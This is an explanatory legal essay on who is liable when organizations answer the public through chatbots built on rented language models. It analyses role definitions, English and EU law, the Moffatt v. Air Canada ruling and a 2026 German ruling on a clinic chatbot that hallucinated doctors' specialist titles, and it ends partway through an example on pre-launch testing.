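# Who is liable when an organization speaks through another company's AI model

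## Who stands behind a chatbot's answer

Companies, clinics and public bodies increasingly use chatbots to answer the public. These chatbots generate their answers with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Most organizations rent the model from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, add their own instructions and documents, and put the result on a website under their own name. When such a chatbot misstates a price, invents a refund policy or spreads a falsehood about somebody, at least two organizations have contributed to the answer. Courts then have to decide which of them pays and whether the person who believed the answer bears part of the loss, mostly using legal rules much older than the technology.

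Four roles recur in these disputes. The provider trains the model or sells access to it. The deployer offers the chatbot to the public under its own name. Many deployers hire an integrator, a firm that builds or configures the chatbot using the provider's model. The user is the person who types the question.

### From question to reply

Suppose a broadband customer is about to move house and asks the chatbot on the company's website whether she can end her contract early without paying a fee. The company's terms waive the €240 fee only if its network does not reach her new address, but the chatbot replies that customers who move pay nothing. She cancels, and the company bills her €240.

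Her question passed first through the web page, which the deployer controls and anyone can view. Errors at this stage are errors of presentation. A chat window headed "Ask us anything about your contract" gives a customer more reason to rely on the reply than one with a warning about mistakes and a link to the terms.

Software behind the page then put her question into a longer text that begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user writes to it. The deployer or its integrator writes these instructions, the provider's servers receive them along with the question, and the customer normally never sees them. The prompt may lack a needed instruction, such as one to pass contract questions to an employee when the documents leave room for doubt. An instruction can also do harm, as when a demand for one-sentence answers makes the model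 omit an exception.

The deployer may not know every instruction the model receives. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, "system" messages are those OpenAI adds. The deployer's standing instructions count as a "developer" message, which ranks one level lower. According to the document, developers may not know that system messages exist or what they contain.

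The next step is retrieval, in which a search program compares the question with the deployer's own documents and copies the best-matching passages into the text given to the model. The deployer owns the documents, but the integrator has often built the search and decided how to split long documents. The customer sees neither unless the reply links to its source. Many things can go wrong at this step that have little to do with artificial intelligence. The folder may still contain last year's terms, or the search may return the sentence that waives a fee but miss the next one, which limits the waiver. The model then works from wrong or incomplete source text.

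The provider's model writes a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This process does not check the reply against the company's terms, so the model can hallucinate, or state something false as fact, even when it has been given the correct passage. The provider controls the training, and a deployer that rents access cannot inspect the model. Some OpenAI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI shows developers and users at most a summary of it. Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer helps little because, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, it will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true.

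A provider can also replace or retune a model without changing the product's name. Such a silent update can invalidate a deployer's testing. The broadband company's chatbot may answer the fee question correctly in March and wrongly in April, even though the company changed nothing. Providers commonly offer dated versions that a deployer can keep using until the provider retires them.

Before the reply appears, it may go through an output filter, a separate program that blocks or rewrites certain content using either a list of rules or another model. The provider and the deployer may each run one, and neither necessarily knows how the other's is set. Filters mostly look for abuse, personal data or dangerous instructions, and a filter of this kind would not catch a polite, grammatical sentence that misstates an exit fee.

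The customer sees only that one sentence under the broadband company's logo, and the provider's name may appear nowhere. If the deployer has kept a log of the prompt, the retrieved passages and the reply, that log is probably the best evidence of where the error entered, and the company she is most likely to sue holds it.

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody has a complete picture of such a chain. The firm that trains the model knows its weaknesses but not how it will eventually be used, while the organization that uses it may never hear of those weaknesses, even though it knows the setting. Commercial confidentiality accounts for some of this ignorance, but some risks arise only when the parts are combined. The answer about the fee could come from a passage that ends one sentence too early, together with an instruction to be brief, and someone who tested the search or the prompt alone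 would see no fault in it.

### Different names for the same roles

A contract, a statute and a provider's published rules may use the same word for three different companies. The EU AI Act (2024) is the most likely source of confusion. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark", as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority". A broadband company that builds its own chatbot on a rented model can therefore be both provider and deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the Act's system providers and deployers from its model providers, the firms that train the models.

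OpenAI calls its business customers developers, while Anthropic calls them operators. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith group Anthropic, operators and users together as "principals", those whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to.

| Role | EU AI Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider: trains the model or sells access | provider of a general-purpose AI model | OpenAI | Anthropic | developer |
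| Integrator: builds the chatbot for a client | provider of the system, if it markets the system under its own name | developer, if it uses OpenAI's interface | operator, if it builds on Anthropic's interface | deployer |
| Deployer: presents the chatbot to the public | deployer, and sometimes provider of the system | developer | operator | user |
| User: asks the question | not a deployer when acting privately | user | user | non-professional user or recipient |

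OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 but kept the division of roles among itself, developers and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

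The distinction between an AI model and an AI system also matters for liability. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that governments and other organizations often define the two terms ambiguously and inconsistently, particularly at the boundary between them. They propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and a system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface. By this definition, the system prompt, document store and filter are all outside the model, so a deployer that writes its own prompt has built part of a system, even if it has never trained anything.

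### Why the software cannot pay

A legal person is anyone or anything that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but software is not. It has no money or insurance, so nobody could collect a judgment against it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a Canadian small claim over a chatbot's wrong advice on a refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

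The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English private law applies to new technology, started from the same point in a July 2026 statement. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. The statement does not bind any court, but it is the most detailed account of the English position.

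An employer is normally liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The taskforce declined to extend it to chatbots, even though they do the work of call-centre employees. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, vicarious liability does not apply to what a tool does, because a tool is not a person, though it can still apply to an employee who uses one. An English claimant who relies on negligence therefore has to find carelessness in some human decision.

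American writers have been more willing to borrow the rule. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, presents the argument that a deployer should take over all the fault a jury assigns to its AI system, either because the system resembles an employee or because it is a product covered by strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Suppose jurors in the broadband case assign 50 percent of the fault to the chatbot, 30 percent to the company and 20 percent to the customer for not reading her contract. If the company takes over the chatbot's share, it owes her 80 percent of €240, or €192. If nobody takes over that share, she gets only the company's 30 percent, or €72.

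A legislature could make software a legal person, as legislatures once did for companies. Unless it also required the software to hold assets or insurance, this would help the firms behind the chatbot avoid liability and leave victims to sue a defendant that couldn't pay them.

### The legal routes

Anyone suing the company behind a chatbot over the chatbot's words must establish attribution, meaning that the law treats the output as the company's own statement or act. Slaughter and May report the taskforce's view that a court would probably attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that offers the chatbot on its website as an authorised source of information. Someone who merely passes on a text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Attribution therefore depends heavily on how the output is presented, which the deployer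 controls.

Once the statement counts as the company's, the customer can allege negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal listed what she must show: the company owed her a duty of care, the statement was untrue or misleading, the company made it carelessly, she reasonably relied on it, and her reliance caused her a loss. Carelessness is difficult to assess because no employee chose the words, so the taskforce would look for it in earlier decisions about design, testing and deployment. For the broadband company, the question would be whether anyone tested the chatbot on cancellation before launch. Deceit requires that someone intended the chatbot to produce a falsehood or was reckless about whether its statement was true, and few chatbot errors will meet that standard.

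Under consumer law, an organization can be liable even if it was not careless. The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit traders from giving false information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or contract that they would not otherwise have made. This applies even if nobody has lost money. In many countries a competitor or a consumer association can bring the case, and the usual result is an order to stop the practice.

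Under contract law, the customer may argue that the chatbot's reply was itself a promise, so the company must waive the fee whether or not it was careless. The company's contract with the model provider determines how they divide a loss, often through liability caps and indemnities.

Defamation law protects people against damaging falsehoods a chatbot spreads about them, even if they have never used it. The claimant has to identify who "published" the words. The taskforce thinks liability could arise where a human reviewed the text or a business deployed the AI to publish statements to the public.

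Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. In England, the taskforce expects it to matter mainly where AI is part of a physical product. The European Union goes further. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. Neither regime would help the broadband customer, because both cover injury and property damage but not purely financial losses like hers.

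Recourse comes last in time. It is a claim by the company that has paid the victim against another company that shares the blame.

### Who answers, who loses, who is to blame

The dispute over €240 contains three separate questions, and each may lead to a different company.

The injured customer dealt only with the broadband company and never agreed to its contract with the model provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that contract divides a loss between deployer and provider but does nothing for the person harmed. A cap in the provider's terms may limit what the broadband company can recover from the provider, but it does not reduce what the company owes the customer.

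The businesses involved have to resolve among themselves who ultimately bears the loss. Sometimes a court holds several companies jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company can then pursue the others for their shares. Probably more often, the deployer pays and then checks whether its contracts let it recover the money. A liability cap may block the claim, or €240 may not be worth a lawsuit against a large foreign supplier.

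Blame depends on what each party did. *Whose Risks Count?* sorts incidents by identifying the component that failed and then who supplied it. An outdated document leads back to the deployer, a hallucination to the model's provider, and a badly built search perhaps to the integrator. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would grade responsibility by how specifically each party's choices aimed at the kind of output that did the harm, and by what that party should have foreseen. The system prompt would add heavily to the deployer's responsibility, because the deployer chose it for this particular chatbot, while the provider trained the model for thousands of uses.

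Should the party to blame for a harm also be the one liable to the victim? *Law at the Speed of AI* favours placing liability for each layer of a system on whoever controls that layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an economic reason for this, taken from the theory of accident law: a party that could prevent harm but never pays for it will spend too little on prevention. In the book's example, the designer of a retrieval layer escapes liability and the employee who approved the last step is held liable.

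A customer cannot see the layers of companies behind a chatbot's answer. If she had to sue the right one, she would first have to work out how the companies are connected, which even they know only in part. If the deployer is liable to her and is left to seek recourse from the others, the investigation falls to the party with the logs and the contracts. This is fair to the deployer only if recourse is available in practice. Where the provider's terms rule it out, the deployer pays for errors it could neither see nor prevent, and the provider has less reason to correct them.

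## The Air Canada ruling of 2024

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer sued the airline over the chatbot on its website, and no supplier of the chatbot took part. The sum was small, but lawyers in several countries still begin with this ruling when they discuss who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes, and many of them describe it inaccurately.

### What the chatbot told the customer

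Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form. Moffatt later gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal a screenshot of this answer.

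The reply gave the wrong rule, but the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada correctly stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day and, by Moffatt's account, an employee said each flight would cost about $380 at the bereavement rate (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the rate afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

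Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home, and exchanged emails with the airline over the next months. On 8 February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim for $880 without a lawyer.

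### The five elements

Moffatt did not name a legal ground for the complaint. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case on written evidence, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation and took the five elements of that claim from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision.

Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service and Moffatt was a consumer. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care that what it told Moffatt was accurate. Wong, writing in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel* in 2026, observes that Rivers cited no authority for this. Few lawyers would dispute that a business owes such a duty to its own customer. It is much less certain that a company that has never dealt with the customer, such as the provider of a rented model, owes one.

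Whether the statement was misleading was hardly in dispute, since the airline had admitted it and its own web page contradicted the chatbot.

Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The airline had argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust the "Bereavement travel" page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. This is a good reason to excuse Moffatt for not checking, but it does not identify anything careless in how the airline built or tested the chatbot. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, called the lack of information on this point unfortunate. The finding is still easy to defend on the facts, because anyone at Air Canada who compared the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to would have noticed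 the conflict.

Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. He also accepted that the reliance had caused a loss. He found that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, which was consistent with Moffatt's asking about the discount beforehand and pursuing it persistently afterwards.

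### The damages

Damages for negligent misrepresentation are meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Rivers measured this as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights were worth when sold. The only evidence of that worth was the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the telephone call. Air Canada had denied "each and every" allegation but offered no figure of its own. Because it was in the best position to know its fares, Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different one. He added taxes and charges to the $380 and refused to deduct a $200 coupon that Moffatt said they had never accepted.

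Moffatt calculated that he had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, which left damages of $650.88. Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in total, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The individual amounts in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision actually add up to slightly different totals:

| | Total used in the decision | Sum of the amounts listed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
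| Should have paid | $979.48 | $969.48 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Both errors favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $20 too little. Rivers also reduced Moffatt's estimate of the loss by $10, although Moffatt's subtraction was correct. Ars Technica reported the original price as $1,640.36, the correct total.

The award roughly matches the discount the chatbot had described, but only because Moffatt could probably have obtained that discount by applying before the trip if he had been given a correct answer. The broadband customer who relied on a false answer about her €240 exit fee may be in a weaker position. If she had to move and would have cancelled whatever the chatbot told her, the false answer did not cause her to owe the fee. She would then have to argue that the reply was a binding promise by the company.

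### What Air Canada argued

In the usual account, Air Canada told a court that its chatbot was a legal person. Schneier and Sanders (2026), for example, write in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the airline called the bot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the Canadian law firm McMillan, attributes the same argument to the airline.

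Rivers reported that Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The phrase "separate legal entity" was his own interpretation of what this argument meant "in effect". He rejected that idea because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

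It is hard to know what the airline meant, since companies are routinely liable for what their agents and employees tell customers. Air Canada's *Domestic Tariff* (2024), which sets out its terms for flights within Canada, may explain the argument. Under a rule last revised in June 2020, "no agent, servant or representative" of the airline has authority to change or waive those terms. The airline's wording is so similar that the employee who represented it may have been paraphrasing this rule. If so, the argument was that the chatbot had no authority to grant a refund the tariff did not allow. A company could make the same argument about a call-centre employee, and making it would not require the company to claim that the chatbot was a person.

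In an email discussion among law professors titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Daly (2024) explained that parties generally may not use lawyers before this tribunal. That may be why the airline's argument was thin. Barry Allan, in the same discussion, wondered whether the airline was borrowing from defamation cases in which courts had held that Google was not responsible for search results produced without human intervention.

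The ruling is weak authority on whether an AI system could be responsible for its own statements, because Rivers rejected an argument that nobody had properly made. A German court has since rejected a similar defence from a clinic, and some legislatures have barred defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy.

### Whether the chatbot used AI

The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but companies could already rent language models then, so the date alone does not show whether the chatbot used one. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson later said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. However, Ars Technica reported that Air Canada's chief information officer had described it in March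 2023 as an AI "experiment". Both statements can be true if the chatbot used an older kind of machine learning to recognise a question and then select a prewritten reply.

If the chatbot used scripted replies, a person at the airline or its supplier probably wrote the false sentence, and the case resembles one about an outdated web page. An employee could have found the mistake by reading the script. A deployer that rents a language model has no complete script to read, because the model generates each reply when the customer asks. It may answer the same question correctly for one customer and wrongly for the next.

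After learning of the spokesperson's statement, Sookman concluded that the ruling merely confirmed long-standing law on programmed computers and offered no insight into chatbots that use AI. That older law is better authority than *Moffatt* for holding companies responsible for their software. Sookman cites a British Columbia judgment, *Century 21 v. Rogers*, in which the judge held that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question". In 1972, an American federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct it to do. That does not describe a language model well, because its developers do not choose its individual answers. The Canadian reasoning fits better because it depends on the company's decision to use the tool.

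### Would the tariff have helped?

Air Canada also relied on its tariff but described the terms without filing the text. Rivers rejected the defence as unproven, holding that a "sophisticated litigant" should know it has to produce a contract to rely on it.

The tariff would have confirmed the airline's account of its policy. Under the bereavement rule, last revised in 2018, a grandparent counts as immediate family, but Air Canada must sell the reduced ticket before travel, and the customer must supply proof of the death before the airline issues it. Moffatt therefore had no contractual right to a later refund. But the claim did not depend on one. Moffatt complained that careless information had led to a loss, and a rule that the chatbot could not change the contract is no defence to that claim.

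A term excluding liability for careless statements would have helped the airline more. Air Canada's April 2024 tariff excludes liability for many kinds of loss connected with its services, "unless such damage is caused by the negligence of the Carrier". The airline last revised that part of the tariff in March 2023, four months after Moffatt's flights, so the earlier wording may have been different. Even a broader exclusion might have failed. The Canadian Transportation Agency can find a tariff term unreasonable and require the airline to amend it, according to the agency's *Sample tariff* (2014). Kelvin Low, another participant in the discussion with Daly, doubted whether a clause limiting the agreement to its written terms could be enforced against a consumer in Canada.

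The tariff probably would not have protected Air Canada from liability unless the 2022 edition contained a much stronger exclusion. It would also have been hard for the airline to argue that Moffatt should have read the tariff. The bereavement rule is on page 93 of 94 in the 2024 edition, and Rivers excused Moffatt for not following a link in the chatbot's own reply.

### Testing, warnings and suppliers

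The ruling doesn't make clear whether Air Canada could have won by showing that it had tested the chatbot carefully. Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for "all the information on its website", which sounds like liability regardless of care. But he also said Moffatt had to prove five elements, one of which was carelessness.

Suppose the broadband company tested its chatbot with 2,000 questions about cancellation before launch and corrected every error it found, but the customer still received a false answer. If the company is responsible for everything on its website, it must compensate her for any loss the answer caused. If it only has to take reasonable care, she may recover nothing. The second reading fits the law of negligence better and matches the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's approach for England, as Slaughter and May describe it. Sookman thinks Air Canada might have tried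 this defence and expects later cases to concentrate on it. The company would have to produce its test records, since the customer is unlikely to have other evidence of what it did.

Air Canada did not rely on a disclaimer either. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot, and a clear warning beside the chat window would have given one. Brent Arnold, a lawyer quoted in CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, thought such a warning would have to be so prominent that customers would see little point in using the chatbot. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer should remove the duty of care entirely, because it would not remove that duty for someone paid to give detailed legal or medical advice.

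A court might also reduce the damages awarded to a customer who ignored a warning or a link. Rivers made no such reduction. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK taskforce would allow this partial defence in AI cases. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the defence is less of a risk for private users than for businesses.

The ruling also leaves open what happens when the company blames its supplier. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a commentary published by the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght, considers how such a dispute might have gone. Air Canada could have brought the supplier into the case and demanded that it cover some or all of the damages. Moffatt would then presumably have sued the supplier too, but had no contract with it, and no Ontario court had decided whether a chatbot supplier owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.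 The supplier would probably have replied that Air Canada had trained the chatbot badly. Each company would have needed technical evidence about its own part of the system, which would have cost far more than $880. In National Magazine, the lawyer Kirsten Thompson compared this to an employer blaming a staffing agency for a bad temporary worker while the agency blames the employer's training.

### How much weight the ruling carries

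The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners, and its decisions do not bind any court. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but enforcing it would not give the tribunal's reasoning more authority. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to CTV News.

No court appears to have followed or distinguished *Moffatt* on this point since. Wong wrote in 2026 that it was apparently the only authority directly on negligent misstatements by chatbots, and Enyo Law reports that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported case about an AI chatbot in South Africa, but they think the courts there could plausibly adopt Rivers's reasoning (*An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, 2026).

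Chatbots may mislead customers more often than the small number of decisions suggests. Wong suggests that few people would find it worthwhile to sue over a single bad answer. A company facing a claim of a few hundred dollars also has good reason to settle, especially after the publicity Air Canada received. The next important ruling may therefore come in a case brought by a claimant with much more at stake, or by an organization that can sue without having lost any money itself.

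## The German clinic's chatbot: prompts as proof of control

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany, ruled on a chatbot that had credited two doctors with qualifications they did not have. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association that had lost no money itself, had sued Aesthetify GmbH, a company offering minimally invasive beauty treatments. The court held the company responsible for the chatbot's answers, and its main evidence was that a new prompt instruction and a filter had been enough to stop the false ones.

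### Three questions about two doctors

Aesthetify's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed officially recognised further training and passed an examination. The company's website had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments.

On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it replied that they were. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Only the first of these titles exists, and neither man holds it. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

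The website had never described the directors as specialists. It had at some point advertised other doctors at the company, some of whom later left, as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have given the directors a colleague's title, but the court did not look for the cause.

On 10 April, the association sent a warning letter demanding €260 for its costs and a signed undertaking to stop making the claims, with a penalty for any breach. Aesthetify immediately had the chatbot switched off. It then had a prompt instruction added to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. By 23 April, the company had told the association that it had dealt with what it called a regrettable technical oversight. It admitted that the answers were false but did not sign the undertaking or pay, and the association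 sued.

The company was the only defendant, as the law firm CMS records in its case tracker, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Some summaries wrongly report that the court held the two doctors liable, including the OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The association could have tried to sue the doctors too, as it had in an earlier case about before-and-after pictures, according to a press release from its lawyers, BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025). In the chatbot case, a court can still order the doctors' detention, as managing directors, if the company culpably ignores the ban.

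### The company's own conduct

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading "commercial acts", which it defines as conduct by a person that promotes a business. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's false answers were not the company's conduct because no human decision lay behind them. It said the chatbot calculated each answer autonomously from statistical probabilities, and nobody at the company directed or checked individual replies.

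The court rejected the defence even assuming that all of this was true. A business can act through a computer program, so nobody at the company had to choose the words. It was enough that Aesthetify was responsible for running the chatbot and had decisive influence over how it communicated with the public. The court found proof of that influence in Aesthetify's ability to get the chatbot reprogrammed without difficulty after the complaint, which stopped the false titles. The company could therefore set the limits within which the chatbot worked, even if it did not control each reply. The judges concluded that the chatbot was merely a technical means of talking to patients, and that the company had sufficient control over it.

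Aesthetify also argued that nobody could establish whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. The court accepted that outsiders could not follow how the chatbot arrived at an answer, but thought this made no legal difference. The company and its contractor had decided to put this chatbot, configured this way, on the website, and that was the human decision the law required. A claimant who relies on this reasoning does not have to find out which part of the system failed.

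Härting, a German law firm, reduces the test to two conditions. The person behind the system must be responsible for the tool and able to exert sufficient influence over it. The system prompt matters mainly to the second condition, because detailed instructions demonstrate the deployer's influence. A deployer would probably not escape liability by writing none, since the court relied on what Aesthetify was able to instruct as well as what it did instruct.

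Of the two parts of the repair, the keyword filter is better evidence of control than the prompt instruction, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, whereas the filter removes the listed word whatever the model has written. The filter shows that Aesthetify could control what reached the patient's screen, though not what the model generated. That should be enough for attribution, since only the text on the screen can mislead anybody.

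It is less clear when a deployer would lack sufficient control. Many small businesses subscribe to a finished chatbot and cannot change its prompt or filters. They can still switch it off, as Aesthetify did when it received the letter. If that power is sufficient, every deployer has control, and the only question is whether the business chose to put the chatbot on its website. The court did not have to decide this. But it mentioned, as a further reason for attribution, that the operator sets the system in motion, which suggests that it would treat a business that cannot modify its chatbot the same way.

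### The contract generator

The court's main precedent was a 2021 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about an online service called Smartlaw. Customers answered questions, and the software assembled a contract from stored clauses. Wolters Kluwer, the publisher that ran the service, was not licensed to practise law. The Hamburg bar association sued because German law reserves legal services for lawyers (Solmecke, 2022).

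The publisher won because it was not providing a legal service. According to the law journal Betriebs-Berater (2021), the Federal Court regarded producing the documents with the software as the publisher's activity, but held that the publisher was not acting in any particular customer's affairs. The judges in Hamm needed only the point that producing the documents was the publisher's activity. If a publisher acts when its software draws up a contract that no employee has looked at, then a clinic also acts when its chatbot answers a patient.

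The judges acknowledged an important difference between the two programs. People had written Smartlaw's clauses in advance, which is why *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* calls it a "pre-programmed contract generator". A language model can produce a sentence that nobody has written or read before. But the court said that both programs handled requests without human involvement, and that the chatbot also drew on material its operator had supplied.

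The second half of that reply is weak, because the false titles were not in the material. *Smartlaw* supports treating automated answers to customers as the business's own acts. It is less useful for the content of an answer that nobody wrote, where the ruling depends on Aesthetify's influence over the chatbot and its decision to use it. The court also cited legal commentaries that already took this view of chatbots, and the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices, whose broad definition of such practices includes any statement or commercial communication by a trader.

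### The outside firm and the accurate documents

Aesthetify said that Curia Consulting GmbH had developed, configured and trained the chatbot on its behalf. The association had no knowledge of this and did not accept it, but the result would have been the same either way. Under section 8(2) of the Unfair Competition Act, a claimant can obtain an injunction against the owner of a business when an employee or contractor of that business commits the infringement. The rule is meant to stop businesses from avoiding responsibility by outsourcing parts of their work. The court applied it to Curia, so Aesthetify was responsible for whatever Curia should have noticed when programming and launching the chatbot.

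This makes the claimant's task much simpler. The association didn't need to know that an integrator existed, let alone prove that it had made a mistake. Aesthetify may be able to recover its costs from the integrator, depending on their contract, which was not before the court. The judgment's account of the facts does not mention whose language model the chatbot used.

The company also argued that its integrator had given the chatbot only accurate material, taken from the texts and frequently asked questions on its own website. The association agreed that these contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. According to CMS, the court said the company would be responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed only with correct data. Marian Klingebiel, the lawyer who wrote the German part of Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), concludes that anyone who uses a chatbot on a website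 bears the risk of hallucination, at least under unfair competition law.

The accuracy of the documents was a weaker defence than it may sound, because clinics advertise the titles their doctors have and seldom list the ones they lack. A search of accurate website texts may therefore have found nothing that contradicted the false answer, leaving the model to answer without the relevant information.

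### Would patients have believed it?

A false statement breaches the Act only if it is likely to change a consumer's decision. Aesthetify argued that these answers could not do so because the public knows that AI makes mistakes. It added that patients would look at the doctor's profile on the website, which was accurate.

The court found no basis for assuming that consumers routinely check what a chatbot tells them. It thought many of them trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they see machines as less prone to error. It also remarked that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its patients distrusted such answers. The court did not address the profile separately.

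They cited no survey or experiment for their view of consumers, and the remark about the company's motives does not prove much, since a clinic might want a chatbot simply because it books appointments cheaply at night. But the result does not depend on patients having unusual faith in machines. Somebody choosing a doctor for a cosmetic procedure obviously cares about the doctor's training, and this chatbot followed each false title with an offer of an appointment. At least some patients would probably have booked without opening the profile.

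### What an easy repair proves

Finally, Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers. It relied on rules for businesses that give others an opportunity to break the law. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, must take reasonable steps to prevent unfair practices by its sellers, but need not do the impossible. The company also cited a 2013 judgment on Google's automatically generated search suggestions, in which the Federal Court made liability depend on whether the operator had neglected reasonable checks.

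The court held that neither set of rules applied because a chatbot, unlike a seller on a marketplace, is not a third party. Aesthetify had therefore committed the infringement itself. The judges added that the company would have lost under those rules too, and they needed to consider foreseeability only for this alternative argument.

The court inferred from the setting that Aesthetify could have foreseen the error. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. Aesthetify evidently understood this, since it advertised the titles of its other doctors, which it at first denied and then admitted eight days before the hearing. The judges reasoned that a careful business in the health sector would have expected patients to ask about its well-known directors and realised that the chatbot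 might hallucinate the answer. The ease of the repair does not show that anyone could have foreseen the error, and the court used it only as proof that preventing the error would have been easy.

Even this more limited use of the repair relies partly on hindsight. Once the warning letter arrived, Aesthetify knew which word to block. Before launch, it would have had to anticipate false statements about prices, side effects, healing times and much else. Searching for such errors can go on indefinitely, even though blocking one that has been reported may take only an afternoon. Härting points out that businesses are likely to learn of an infringement only when they see the faulty output.

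Whether a test before launch would have caught the mistake depends on how often the chatbot made it. Suppose the clinic had asked ten times whether its directors were specialists. If the chatbot answered falsely half the time, the chance of seeing at least one false answer would have been about 99.9 percent (1 − 0.5¹⁰). If it answered falsely once in 500 attempts, the chance would have been about 2 percent (1 − 0.998¹⁰).

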